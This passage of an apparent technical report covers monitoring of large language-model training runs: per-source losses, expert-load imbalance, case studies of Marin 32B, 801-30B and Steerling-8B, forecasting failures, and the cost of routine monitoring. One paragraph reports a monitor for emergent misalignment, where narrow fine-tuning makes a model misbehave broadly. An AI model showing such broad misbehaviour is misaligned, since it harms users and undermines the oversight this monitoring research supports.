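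The view that averages hide abrupt changes is hard to refute if its supporters can always divide the data further. To make it testable, researchers should fix the groups of tokens in advance, using one half of the probe data or a sibling run, and then date the changes on the other half. For each group, they could measure the width of the change:

width = tokens seen when 90% of the improvement is complete / tokens seen when 10% is complete

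If the model learns in discrete steps, each group should improve over a narrower range of training tokens as the groups become more specific and the checkpoints closer together. If most groups still took a tenfold increase in tokens to improve, however finely the researchers divided them, that would be strong evidence for gradual learning.

If a model has global stages, many groups should also change together. Suppose a team followed 500 groups, about as many as Gordon and colleagues found in Pythia-14M, and divided the run into 50 equal intervals of log tokens. If onsets were independent and equally likely to fall in any interval, each interval would contain about ten, with a standard deviation of about three. An interval with 25 would be very unlikely by chance and would be worth investigating, starting with the learning rate and the data mixture. If the number of onsets changed only slowly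 from one interval to the next throughout the run, each skill might still appear abruptly, but the model as a whole would have no stages.

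## Runs monitored while they trained

The studies of public checkpoints all analyzed finished runs. Developers who log statistics during training can measure every few steps without saving or reloading the weights, and they still have the gradients and optimizer state. Their logs also cover the trillions of tokens after the early transitions, where studies of public checkpoints have found the least. So far, developers have mostly found faults in that later period.

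### What a run can log as it goes

Training already computes losses, gradients and activations, so telemetry mostly summarises numbers held briefly in GPU memory. No single GPU holds all of them, because each processes part of the batch and usually stores only a shard of the weights. The GPUs therefore have to combine their results.

| Quantity | What each GPU computes | How the run combines the results |
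|---|---|---|
| Loss by data source | Sum of the losses and number of tokens for each source | Adds both, then divides |
| Gradient, weight and update norms by layer | Sum of the squared entries in its shard | Adds, then takes the square root |
| Activation scale by layer | Sum of the squared activations and their number | Adds both, divides, takes the square root |
| Largest activation or attention logit | Its own maximum | Takes the largest |
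| Expert load | Number of tokens sent to each expert | Adds, then compares the experts |

To compute the gradient norm, the run must average the gradients over the batch before taking the norm. If two GPUs compute gradients of 3 and −1 for the same weight, the average gradient is 1 and its norm is 1, but the average of the two norms is 2.

Attention logits are the scores that determine how strongly a head attends to each earlier token, and very large ones can destabilise training. Fast attention code never stores the full table of logits, so it has to record the maximum as it runs. According to *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Kimi K2 clip the query and key weights to keep these logits from growing too large. The developers of LongCat-Flash track the similarity between the router's weights for different experts.

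Calculating a loss for each layer takes more computation because the run has to apply the readout to that layer's activations. With layers 10,000 units wide and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, this would add about 3% to the computation in the example model's forward pass for each layer measured. Developers can reduce the extra computation by using a small sample of tokens.

For the other quantities, communication takes more time than arithmetic. The first system in the *Beam Model Technical Report* was slow because it made a separate exchange between machines for every metric, so the developers measured only every 100 steps and lost most of the detail about changes over time. The rebuilt system packs all the metrics into one exchange per group of machines and logs every 10 steps, which adds an average of 0.1 seconds per step. A step in the example run lasts about 28 seconds, so the same delay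 would slow it by about 0.4%.

*Motif 3* (2026) describes another way to reduce monitoring overhead. Its developers split each batch into microbatches and collect expert statistics only on the last microbatch of a step. The counts are noisier because they include fewer tokens.

The monitored statistics also need a baseline. *GNMR* (2026) compares each gradient norm with its own recent history, because typical norms differ across parts of a network. *Summer-22B* (2026), which describes a video model, instead used a theory of how weights and updates should grow, and treated any layer that left the predicted range as a warning. *Motif 3* uses a fixed rule that treats an activation more than about ten times the typical size as an early sign of trouble.

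### Loss by data source

To log a loss for each source, the data loader labels every token with the source it came from. One label per training sequence would not be enough, because a sequence often contains several documents. The run then computes:

loss for source s = sum of losses on tokens from s / number of tokens from s

Both totals cover all GPUs. If one GPU has 900 code tokens with an average loss of 1.0 and another has 100 with an average of 2.0, the correct loss for code is 1.1. Averaging the two GPUs' averages would give 1.5.

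This takes almost no communication, since each GPU would send about 8 kilobytes for the 1,053 data subsets in *No Second Run*. If those subsets were equally large, each would contribute about 70,000 tokens to one of the example run's batches. With a standard deviation of 3 per token, the standard error of each subset's mean would be about 0.011 at each step and 0.001 after averaging 100 steps. Both errors would be somewhat larger because tokens in the same document are correlated.

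Separate losses also show whether a change in the overall training loss comes from the model or from the data. If p is a source's share of the tokens before the change and L its loss afterwards, then:

change in average loss = Σ p × (change in L) + Σ L × (change in p)

The first sum is the effect of changes in the model, and the second is the effect of the new mixture. The developers of 801-30B, the model in *No Second Run*, cut web text from 48% to 23% of the mixture after 7 trillion tokens. The new mixture alone would probably have shifted the training loss at the first step that used it, as in the earlier example of web text and code.

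These losses don't replace fixed probe data, because the text within a source can also change during a run.

### Marin's public log

Marin, a project that develops language models in public, published a retrospective on training a 32-billion-parameter model with 6.4 trillion tokens. The model card links to the run's logs, so outsiders can check the retrospective against them.

For about 70,000 steps, the loss spiked often but recovered each time. The developers added telemetry and found that the size of the weight update regularly jumped first, then the gradient norm, then the loss. They capped the gradient norm at 0.2, its usual value. When that failed, they limited any update whose size was more than two standard deviations above the average of the previous 128 steps, and later skipped such updates. The spikes continued, though they may have become milder.

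At step 80,000 the spikes became unavoidable. The developers restarted from that checkpoint with rebuilt optimizer values, then tried a different optimizer, but the run became unstable again both times. They then added QK-Norm, which prevents extreme logits by rescaling the vectors that attention heads compare. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared.

The telemetry gave a short warning of each spike but did not identify the cause. The developers found it by trying remedies, and the one that worked suggested that the problem was in attention. Trial runs would not have helped much, since models with 22 and 70 billion parameters had trained smoothly in Marin's trials.

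Later, near step 190,000, the training loss shifted to a different level and stayed there, although the data mixture had not changed and the validation loss was steady. The developers suspected their shuffling method, which read item number (ax + b) mod N at position x, where N is the number of items and a and b are constants. For some values of a, this method puts related text in neighbouring batches. They went back to step 160,000 and repeated the phase with a better shuffle and cleaner mathematics data, and the shift did not recur. Anyone watching only the training loss could have mistaken the shift for a stage boundary.

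A log also has to include events outside the model. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes moving the run to a different type of processor when capacity became scarce. For about 2,500 steps before the move, the developers used a 6% smaller batch because it divided evenly among the available machines. In an earlier 8-billion-parameter run, Marin lowered the learning rate for 1,000 steps in every 10,000, then switched to 2,000 in every 20,000. Some evaluation losses improved significantly after the switch, but others did not. Without a record of the schedule, these improvements could look like the model learning a new group of skills.

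### 801-30B and the unbalanced layers

801-30B, from the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI, is the most informative case for structural monitoring because its developers compared internal metrics with benchmark scores throughout the run. The model has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token. The developers trained it on 11.8 trillion tokens after stopping two pilot runs at 1 trillion and 3 trillion.

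Their main metric for expert load was MaxVio, short for maximal violation. For one layer, it is usually defined as:

MaxVio = (load of the busiest expert − average load) / average load

MaxVio is 0 when all experts receive the same number of tokens. 801-30B follows the design of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts in each layer and sends every token to 8 of them, so an average expert receives 6.25% of the tokens. At a MaxVio of 5, the busiest expert receives 37.5%. The highest possible value is 15, when one expert receives every token.

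The hidden imbalance mentioned at the start arose in layers 15 and 18 of the second pilot. Layer 15's MaxVio had passed 14 by 3 trillion tokens, so by the definition above, one of its experts was receiving at least about 94% of all tokens. The aggregate over all layers stayed normal, perhaps because it is a simple average. With 46 layers at a MaxVio of 1 and two at 14, the average is only about 1.5.

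The same pattern appeared in a much longer run. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the median layer's MaxVio stayed near 1.2 while the worst layer's rose to about 12 by 12 trillion tokens, so logging each layer separately is worth the small extra effort.

A low MaxVio can also be a bad sign. In the first pilot of 801-30B, a strong penalty on uneven loads kept MaxVio low in every layer, and the developers worried that the experts could not specialise. *Motif 3* warns that token counts can stay balanced even after the experts have lost their specialisation, so its developers also track the size of the experts' outputs.

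To find the cause of the imbalance, the 801-30B team had AI agents compare the metrics with more than 130 versions of the training code and 106 settings. The agents traced it to a change in the balancing penalty and how that change interacted with the optimizer. Between the pilots and the main run, the team weakened the penalty a hundredfold, lowered the learning rate, gave the router a different optimizer, and balanced the load over the whole batch instead of each microbatch. At 3 trillion tokens, layer 15's MaxVio was about 5 in the main run and more than 14 in the pilot. Because several settings changed together, the team does not claim to know which one helped.

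They describe five faults that they diagnosed this way in about a month:

| What they noticed | What they changed |
|---|---|
| Expert loads were too even everywhere, or very uneven in a few layers | Balanced the load over the whole batch |
| Weight and gradient norms followed different trends in different parts of the model | Reassigned the optimizers |
| Pilot models wrote advertisements | Filtered the web text more strictly |
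| The router's scores followed abnormal trends | Exempted some parameters from weight decay |
| Resuming with the data split among a different number of model copies changed the data order | Restored the original order |

Internal metrics revealed at least three of these. The data-order fault also matters to anyone repeating part of a training run from a checkpoint, because using a different number of machines could accidentally change the data.

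### Did the imbalance predict a plateau?

In the main run, layer 15's MaxVio rose sharply between about 2.2 and 6 trillion tokens and then stayed high. Benchmark gains shrank over the same period and had largely stopped by its end. The 801-30B developers suggest that layer-by-layer metrics can be used to detect a problem while benchmark scores are still improving, but they call the link between the MaxVio rise and the benchmark slowdown a possible association.

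The evidence that the imbalance gives early warning of the plateau is weak. The paper treats the average score as nearly flat from 4.1 trillion tokens. The imbalance had been rising for about 1.9 trillion tokens by then, but much of the rise came after the plateau had begun. There was also only one main run. Gains usually shrink as training continues, so any metric that drifted upward over those months would appear to predict the slowdown.

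It is also doubtful that the model had stopped improving. The developers gave checkpoints from across the plateau the same light fine-tuning on 6.3 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instructions, then tested them on a separate set of 13 benchmarks.

| Training tokens | Average score before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 trillion | 60.96 | 65.34 |
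| 7 trillion | 60.76 | 66.83 |
| 8.1 trillion | 64.59 | 70.54 |
| 11.5 trillion | 65.21 | 72.93 |

Before fine-tuning, the score fell by 0.2 points between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, it rose by 1.5 points. The gain from 8.1 to 11.5 trillion was 2.4 points after fine-tuning and only 0.6 before. (The first two checkpoints received two passes over the fine-tuning data and the last two received one, so the pairs are not comparable with each other.)

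The developers fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints could be noise. The upward trend is more convincing because most of the intermediate checkpoints follow it. Rankings were less stable, with a rank correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning of 0.80 in the earlier group of 13 checkpoints and 0.44 in the later group of ten.

The rise in layer 15's MaxVio therefore overlapped with a plateau in one kind of test, while another showed continued learning. Similarly, in the crosscoder study of Pythia-1B, features for grammatical categories became important after accuracy had levelled off, so a flat benchmark curve is not enough to date the end of a developmental stage.

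The largest change in the second half of the run followed a switch to training data with less web text. The average score before fine-tuning rose from 60.76 to 64.05 within half a trillion tokens of the switch. The developers changed the model's position encoding at the same step, so the data may not fully explain the rise.

A team can afford to fine-tune checkpoints occasionally. In the example run, one pass over 6.3 billion tokens would cost about $5,400 per checkpoint, or $135,000 for 25 checkpoints. Fine-tuning all 1,000 would take nearly a third as much computation as the training itself.

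### Steerling-8B and built-in interpretability metrics

The 801-30B team measured quantities that any mixture-of-experts model has. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a model whose developers, at Guide Labs, built the things they wanted to monitor into its architecture. Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and learns to fill in masked tokens instead of only predicting the next one. Just before the readout, a module splits the activations h into three parts:

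h = k + u + ε

Here k comes from a library of more than 33,000 concepts with human labels, u comes from further concepts that the model discovers during training, and ε is the remainder. Other models had labelled the training text with concepts so that the module could learn to recognise them.

Madsen and colleagues trained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens in about 21 days. Every 50 billion tokens, they saved a checkpoint, computed four interpretability metrics, and ran five benchmarks.

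| Metric | What it measures | What happened during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Errors in recognising labelled concepts | Fell early, then rose slightly |
| Concept independence loss | Linear dependence between k and u; lower is better | Stayed low, then rose sharply in the final third, to about 2.7 |
| Concept contribution | Share of each prediction that comes from k and u instead of ε | Rose from 0.62 to 0.85 after a small early dip |
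| Known concept alignment | How well a concept's most favoured tokens match its label, on a scale of 1 to 5 | Rose to nearly 4 in the first third, then slipped back |

The rise in independence loss means that the labelled and discovered parts began to carry overlapping information, which makes explanations that credit a prediction to a labelled concept less reliable. Validation loss had levelled off by then and did not reflect the change. The rise did not look like ordinary development, since Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that all four metrics improve with more training computation across models.

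The developers saw the rise but expected it to reverse, so they let the run finish. Afterwards they compared the curve with the training schedules. The share of masked tokens had climbed from about 20% toward 80%. Over the same period, the developers had also given the model the correct concepts less often, leaving it to use its own guesses more. Since both schedules changed together, this comparison can't show which one mattered. The small test runs had not shown the problem.

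They tested more directly a related explanation, that the masking schedule had lowered accuracy on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Accuracy had peaked halfway through pretraining and then fallen by about a quarter. Starting from the final pretraining checkpoint, they trained one copy for 10 billion tokens with heavy masking and another with masking rates spread evenly. MMLU accuracy fell from 30% to 28% with heavy masking and rose to 42% with even masking. This is good evidence that the masking schedule caused the decline, because the two copies differed only in their schedule.

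The team also did not discover until the end that the model was weak at mathematics and programming, because none of its five regular benchmarks tested either subject. Just over 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion training tokens came from those subjects.

Steerling's metrics need the concept module, which makes up about 4% of the parameters at this size, and concept labels for the whole training corpus, so they can't simply be added to an ordinary model. Taking the same measurements on a finished model would require a separately trained tool such as a crosscoder.

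### Telemetry in reinforcement learning

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, estimates that internal monitoring added about 9% to post-training runs in which models learned from rewards for correct answers, the highest overhead among these reports. Verma measured how far the model's predictions on a fixed set of neutral prompts had moved from the original model's, how far its activations had shifted, and how evenly each layer used its experts.

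In the example run, 9% would cost $1.5 million, but that percentage does not apply to pretraining because Verma worked with one or a few GPUs and much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating text. The percentage also depends on how often the measurements run.

One of Verma's runs had an automatic limit on entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are. Verma stopped the run near step 50, when entropy fell below that limit. Validation accuracy was 58.6% and still rising, and it reached 65.3% at step 70 after Verma resumed the run. The drop in entropy was real, but abandoning the run because of it would have lost this improvement.

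### Telling faults from stages

A fault and a developmental stage can produce the same bend in a curve, but a fault should go away when developers fix its cause. Marin's spikes ended once the attention heads had QK-Norm, and the shift in its training loss did not recur with the new shuffle. A developmental stage should still appear if the team repeats that stretch of training without the suspected fault, and the model should compute differently before and after it.

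Sudden faults and slow changes also need different alarms. Marin compared each update with the previous 128 steps, which suits sudden faults. If normal updates followed a bell curve, this rule would flag about 2.3% of them, or some 6,000 steps in the example run. That is acceptable for automatic clipping but far too many for people to investigate. The rule can also miss a slow change, because the average of the previous 128 steps moves with it. The imbalance in layer 15 grew over roughly 113,000 steps, nearly 900 times as long as Marin's window. To detect such a change, a team has to compare measurements hundreds of billions of tokens apart.

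| Model | What changed | Likely cause | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 32B | Repeated loss spikes | Attention design | Spikes ended after the switch to QK-Norm |
| Marin 32B | Training loss shifted, validation loss did not | Poor shuffling | Shift did not recur with a new shuffle and cleaner mathematics data |
| 801-30B, second pilot | Two layers became unbalanced | Balancing penalty and optimizer | Less imbalance after several changes at once |
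| 801-30B, main run | Layer 15 became unbalanced from 2.2 trillion tokens | Unknown | None |
| Steerling-8B | MMLU accuracy fell from the midpoint | Heavy masking | Direct comparison of two schedules |
| Steerling-8B | Concept independence worsened in the final third | Masking and concept schedules | Timing only |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Activations in early layers grew from 7.5 trillion tokens | Unknown | None |

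None of these is a confirmed developmental stage. Researchers may have even fewer dates to investigate in a run without faults. For example, the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model that trained on 17 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

The two unexplained changes are the best candidates for developmental changes, though both look more like faults. Activations grew in Nemotron 3 Ultra but not in its smaller relatives, Nano and Super, and large spikes followed at about 11 trillion tokens. The run also diverged twice. The developers traced one divergence, at around 8 trillion tokens, to a change in numerical precision, but could not explain the other.

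A direct test in 801-30B would be to disable layer 15's busiest expert in checkpoints from before and after the rise and compare the loss on each data source. If disabling the expert raised the loss on only a few sources before the rise but on nearly all of them after it, the layer's role had changed. If it made little difference in either checkpoint, the router was probably wasting capacity.

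## Tests of whether early signals predict later training

In 801-30B, the possible link between the imbalance in layer 15 and the later plateau comes from curves of the whole run. A monitor has to work during training, without later data. A few studies have tested signals under that condition, mostly on small models or in fine-tuning.

### Finding, recognizing and forecasting a boundary

Retrospective detection finds a stage boundary in a finished run, using checkpoints from both sides of it. Concurrent detection identifies the boundary soon after the run crosses it, using only what the developers have recorded so far. Prospective detection forecasts what will change and roughly when.

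For monitoring, developers must detect a boundary during the run or predict it. If they learn of a boundary within a day or two, they can test the new checkpoint for dangerous abilities and keep the recovery checkpoints from around the boundary before the system deletes them. A forecast would also let them save checkpoints more often beforehand or change the training. Finding a boundary after the run can only help them explain the finished model or plan the next one.

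By these definitions, nearly all the evidence that a model's internals can give early warnings is still retrospective, including the evidence for the local learning coefficient (LLC), as Barez and colleagues stress.

### How smoothing delays an alarm

Part of the problem is that noisy curves need smoothing, and most smoothing uses later checkpoints. Suppose a team averages each LLC estimate with the two before it and the two after it:

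| Checkpoint | LLC estimate | Average of five | Checkpoint at which the average is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | |
| 2 | 12 | | |
| 3 | 14 | 13.4 | 5 |
| 4 | 16 | 14.0 | 6 |
| 5 | 15 | 13.8 | 7 |
| 6 | 13 | | |
| 7 | 11 | | |

The smoothed curve peaks at checkpoint 4, but the team cannot see this until checkpoint 7, when the average first falls. With the example run's spacing of 20 billion tokens, the delay is 60 billion tokens, or about six hours of training. If the average includes k checkpoints on each side and the spacing is G tokens:

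delay = (k + 1) × G

Smoothing over 25 checkpoints on each side reduces independent noise about sevenfold and increases the delay to 520 billion tokens, a little over two days. That would still be soon enough for most purposes. The delay is longer if the smoothing window covers a fixed fraction of the training so far, as it does on a logarithmic scale. A window that reaches 10% ahead would delay detection of a boundary at 10 trillion tokens by at least 1 trillion tokens, or more than four days.

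The Gaussian process that Hoogland and colleagues used can fit a curve up to the newest checkpoint. But the estimated slope there may change sign when later checkpoints are added, so a boundary identified early may later disappear.

### Forecasting a run from its first fifth

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested forecasts on 682 public training runs. There were 150 each from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and 232 that individual users had posted online. Each forecaster saw the first 20% of a run's curve and predicted its value at eight later points. Eleven language models also received the run's settings, a description and parts of the training code. The score compares each forecast with simply repeating the last observed value:

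skill = 1 − forecast error / error of repeating the last value

A skill of 0.66 therefore means that about a third of the error remains.

| Curves | Best language model with full information | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in pretraining and fine-tuning | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning, mostly rewards | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs posted by individual users | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On loss curves, the difference in the table is small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did better on them when it saw only the curve, with a skill of 0.71. The language models' advantage was clearer on noisy rewards.

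Information about similar runs helped more. When Zhao and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three most similar runs in a database of 1,726, the model's error in predicting loss curves fell by 39%. With a database of only 17 runs, the error fell by about 10%, and the true reduction could have been zero. A frontier developer has many small runs but few or none as large as the one it wants to predict, so even the most similar run may be too different to help.

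The models could also account for later changes to training that were described to them. Among 72 training runs of a small language model, some froze the token embeddings partway through, after the observed part had ended. Given a description of the code, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly chose the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs that differed in whether the embeddings were frozen. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098, and the actual increase was 0.116.

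None of this shows when one stage ends and the next begins, because a good forecast of the average loss will be as smooth as the loss itself. The forecast could still serve as a baseline, since it would be worth investigating if the loss departed from it and no planned change explained why.

### Warnings of failing runs

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could predict which runs would fail. They took 100 runs with failures such as collapsed rewards or loss that jumped and never recovered, and matched each with two healthy runs. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen failing run above a randomly chosen healthy one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

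When the monitors' data ended 2% of the planned training before the failure, the best language models scored 0.73 to 0.74. When the data ended 10% before the failure, the same models scored 0.61 to 0.67. In the example run, those lead times would be 400 billion and 2 trillion tokens. Most of the signal came from recent data. Given only the first 10% of a run, or only its settings, two of the models scored no higher than 0.56.

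In a second test, the monitors followed each run from checkpoint to checkpoint and could raise one alarm. Zhao and colleagues set the thresholds to allow a false alarm on about one healthy run in five. A rule based on loss spikes caught 17% of the failures, one based on gradient norms caught 30%, and the best language model caught 36%. Decision trees trained on statistics of the curves did best, at 41%. (A threshold on one reinforcement learning statistic caught 51%, but Zhao and colleagues had used that same statistic to label 38 of the failures.)

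Even the best of these would be hard to use where failures are rare. If 50 out of 1,000 runs failed, the decision trees would catch about 20 of them and raise about 195 false alarms, so only about one alarm in ten would be right.

The test used only the numbers that developers had logged, and many of the failures were types specific to reinforcement learning. It therefore doesn't show whether richer internal statistics would be better predictors in pretraining.

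### Thousands of small runs

Predictions can be much more accurate when there are thousands of similar runs to learn from. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) trained 23,788 image classifiers across three architectures and two datasets, each for 15 epochs, or passes through the training data. They then used decision trees to predict each run's outcome from its first five epochs and four settings: learning rate, batch size, weight decay and whether the network used batch normalization.

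The telemetry included the loss, the training accuracy, the growth of the weights and, measured once, the share of inactive units in the second-to-last layer. It also included a signal-to-noise ratio for the gradient:

gradient signal-to-noise = average over sampled weights of |mean gradient| / standard deviation of the gradient

The mean and standard deviation are taken over batches within an epoch, so the ratio is high when successive batches push a weight in the same direction.

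On runs set aside for testing, the predictions explained 92% to 99% of the variance in final accuracy, depending on the architecture and dataset. The AUROC for predicting failure was at least 0.991. To isolate the value of the gradient and weight statistics, Naik and colleagues compared predictors that were not given the settings. Adding these statistics to the loss and accuracy curves raised R² in all six combinations of architecture and dataset, but by only 0.005 to 0.060.

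The predictor missed 19 of 289 failures that came after the fifth epoch. Many of these runs had looked normal for five epochs before collapsing, which is the most important kind of failure to catch when monitoring a long run.

Several things made this problem easier than monitoring a frontier run. The predictor was trained on about 3,200 finished runs in each combination, and five epochs is a third of the training. Many runs failed because their settings were bad, whereas a frontier developer rules out such settings in smaller trials. Naik and colleagues also warn that some test runs probably had settings very close to those of runs in the predictor's training set.

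A frontier developer would have to train the predictor on small models and apply it to a large one. Naik and colleagues, who did not test language models, found that this kind of transfer often works but can fail badly. For one simple architecture, a predictor of whether a model's accuracy would be above the median had an AUROC of 0.998 when trained on the same architecture, but 0.716 when trained on a different one with the same images.

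### Do internal statistics warn earlier than the loss?

In *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, Wang (2026) tested this directly in a preregistered experiment. Wang trained a 600-million-parameter language model normally for 300 steps, then split the run into a healthy branch and three damaged ones. One trained repeatedly on the same eight examples, another used a learning rate 15 times too high, and the third switched to mathematics problems at eight times the normal rate. Repeating this with three random seeds gave nine damaged runs. Wang set the alarm thresholds on two seeds and tested them on the third.

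The monitor combined RankMe with several related activation statistics. It detected the damage in all nine runs, within 10 to 60 steps of the split. But it gave an earlier warning than the loss on held-out text in only one run, by 10 steps, and it raised false alarms on healthy training.

The internal statistics were more useful for diagnosis. In a separate set of longer runs, training on eight repeated examples left the held-out loss 75% higher than in healthy runs, yet RankMe rose. With the excessive learning rate, RankMe fell when computed after subtracting the average activation. A monitor that flagged only falls in RankMe would have rated the most damaged model as the healthiest. A healthy range would be even harder to define in pretraining, where RankMe normally rises and falls.

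*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports a similar result for a monitor of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow data makes a model misbehave more widely. In 24 runs, both the measured rate of misalignment and the monitor's prediction crossed a threshold of 6%. The prediction crossed at the same checkpoint as the measured rate in 16 of these runs, earlier in four and later in four. Its average lead was 0.4 steps, so the monitor gave little advance warning. It did detect misalignment well as it occurred, with a false-positive rate of 2.0%, and all five false positives came in runs that later crossed the threshold.

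### Forecasts of particular transitions

The closest thing to a forecast of a developmental transition is a formula for when induction heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with different batch sizes B (in sequences) and context lengths C (in tokens). They found that:

tokens until induction heads form ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

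Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. Developers know the batch size (B) and context length (C) before training starts, so they can calculate the token count in advance. For the example run, with batches of 18,144 sequences and a context of 4,096 tokens, the formula gives about 6.5 billion tokens, or step 88.

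However, Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to runs whose dates they already knew. They found each date by fitting straight segments to the whole curve, which again requires later checkpoints. The example run's batches are also about 37 times larger than the largest they studied.

The formula does poorly on the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied. With B at 100 and C at 1,024, it predicts that induction heads form at about 145 million tokens, but they began to form at about 870 million, six times as many. The model's small vocabulary may be one reason, since Aoyama and colleagues expect vocabulary size to affect the timing. The formula also predicts a much weaker effect of context length than Muşat and colleagues found. Doubling the context length raises the predicted token count by only 30% and lowers the predicted number of steps.

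Barez and colleagues describe two other partial successes. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task, which made the ability to do it appear in weaker models than usual. From these results, they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. Biderman and colleagues used smaller models and partly trained checkpoints to forecast which passages a model would memorise. Both methods predict what a finished model will do, not when a stage will begin during training.

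Geometric signals may give earlier warning in small models. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) proposes a curvature statistic as a warning of grokking, but *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that this statistic also rises in runs that never generalise.

### False alarms in a long run

Even an accurate monitor produces many false alarms if it checks often and real boundaries are rare. With n checks and a false-alarm rate of α per check, the expected number of false alarms is nα. Suppose the example run has five real boundaries and a monitor catches four of them:

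| False-alarm rate per check | False alarms in 1,000 checkpoints | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms with 40 statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 7% | 2,000 |
| 1% | 10 | 29% | 400 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 80% | 40 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 98% | 4 |

The table is optimistic because a stricter threshold would usually miss more real boundaries. To keep the chance of any false alarm over the whole run below 5%, a single statistic would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% per check. If its noise followed a bell curve, the threshold would be about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean.

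Requiring an alarm at two checkpoints in a row would reduce false alarms. If the errors were independent, a 1% rate would then produce about 0.1 false alarms instead of 10, but detection would come another 20 billion tokens later. Smoothed curves would benefit much less, because neighbouring values share most of their data.

How many false alarms a team can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. Ten unnecessary pauses in training would be much harder to accept than ten unnecessary rounds of light fine-tuning, which would cost about $54,000 in the example run.

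The false-alarm rate is also difficult to establish. If a monitor raises no alarm in n independent checks of healthy training, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would therefore take about 3,000 healthy checks without an alarm, the number in three complete runs of the example model. Even three runs may not be enough, because neighbouring checkpoints are not fully independent.

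## What routine structural monitoring of a frontier run would take

A team that accepts some false alarms still has to decide which statistics to compute, how often, and who will look at them. Computing the statistics takes the smallest share of the resources needed for monitoring.

### A combined schedule

The table collects the earlier estimates for the example run. The delay is the longest time between a change in the model and the first result that could show it.

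| Statistic | How often | Share of training compute | Storage | Delay | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Losses by source and gradient norms at every step; layer and expert statistics every 10 | 0.36% | A few gigabytes | 5 minutes | Engineer on call, with automatic alarms |
| Critical sharpness | Every 1,000 steps | 0.20% | Almost none | 8 hours | Optimization researchers |
| Probe-set losses and effective rank | All 1,000 checkpoints | 0.11% | 2 petabytes of weights, 240 gigabytes of token losses | 2 to 3 hours | Evaluation team |
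| LLC on three texts, 4,400 passes each | 50 checkpoints | 0.11% | None extra | 2 days | Interpretability researchers |
| Crosscoders for five layers | 10 checkpoints | 0.05% | 400 terabytes, temporarily | Weeks | Interpretability researchers |
| **Total** | | **0.83%** | | | |

At the earlier price of $17 million for the training computation, this comes to about $140,000. Collecting the layer and expert statistics takes about a second each time, so collecting them at every step would slow the run by 3.6%. Telemetry and critical sharpness use the training GPUs and would together delay the run by about 12 hours. Separate machines can compute the other statistics from saved weights.

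The LLC row assumes fifty evenly spaced checkpoints, 400 billion tokens apart. Averaging each estimate with its four nearest neighbours would therefore delay the detection of a boundary by 1.2 trillion tokens, or about five days. With this schedule, the team would mostly use the LLC to examine boundaries that other statistics had suggested, although the LLC has the best record of finding boundaries in a small language model. Estimating it at all 1,000 checkpoints would cut the delay to about six hours but raise the total to 2.9% of training compute.

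### When the total passes 1% and 10%

The number of passes per LLC estimate and the number of checkpoints that get one have the largest effect on the total. Everything else in the schedule takes 0.72% of training compute. With three texts and batches of 32,768 tokens, the total is:

share of training compute ≈ 0.72% + 0.00000049% × checkpoints × passes

| Passes per estimate | 10 checkpoints | 50 checkpoints | 250 checkpoints | 1,000 checkpoints |
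|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 4,400 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6% | 25% | 124% | 492% |

The total exceeds 1% when the number of checkpoints times the number of passes per estimate is more than about 570,000, for example with 130 checkpoints at 4,400 passes each. It exceeds 10% at about 19 million. A team that estimated the LLC at every checkpoint would reach 10% with 19,000 passes per estimate, well within the range the literature recommends. Whether LLC monitoring is practical therefore depends mainly on whether short chains are accurate enough, which nobody has shown for large models.

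These figures also hold only if sampling uses the GPUs as efficiently as training does. If it ran as slowly as in the Pythia estimates, the LLC estimates would take 0.5% of the GPU time instead of 0.11%, and the whole schedule would take 1.2%.

Doubling the number of saved checkpoints to 2,000 would add little computation (0.11% for the probe set), but storing the extra weights for a year would cost $480,000.

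### Sharded weights and mixtures of experts

It is unclear whether the statistics work on a model like the one in the example, and more money would not settle the question. That model is a mixture of experts split across many machines, while the main LLC and critical sharpness results come from Pythia and OLMo-2, which are dense models that use all their weights for every token.

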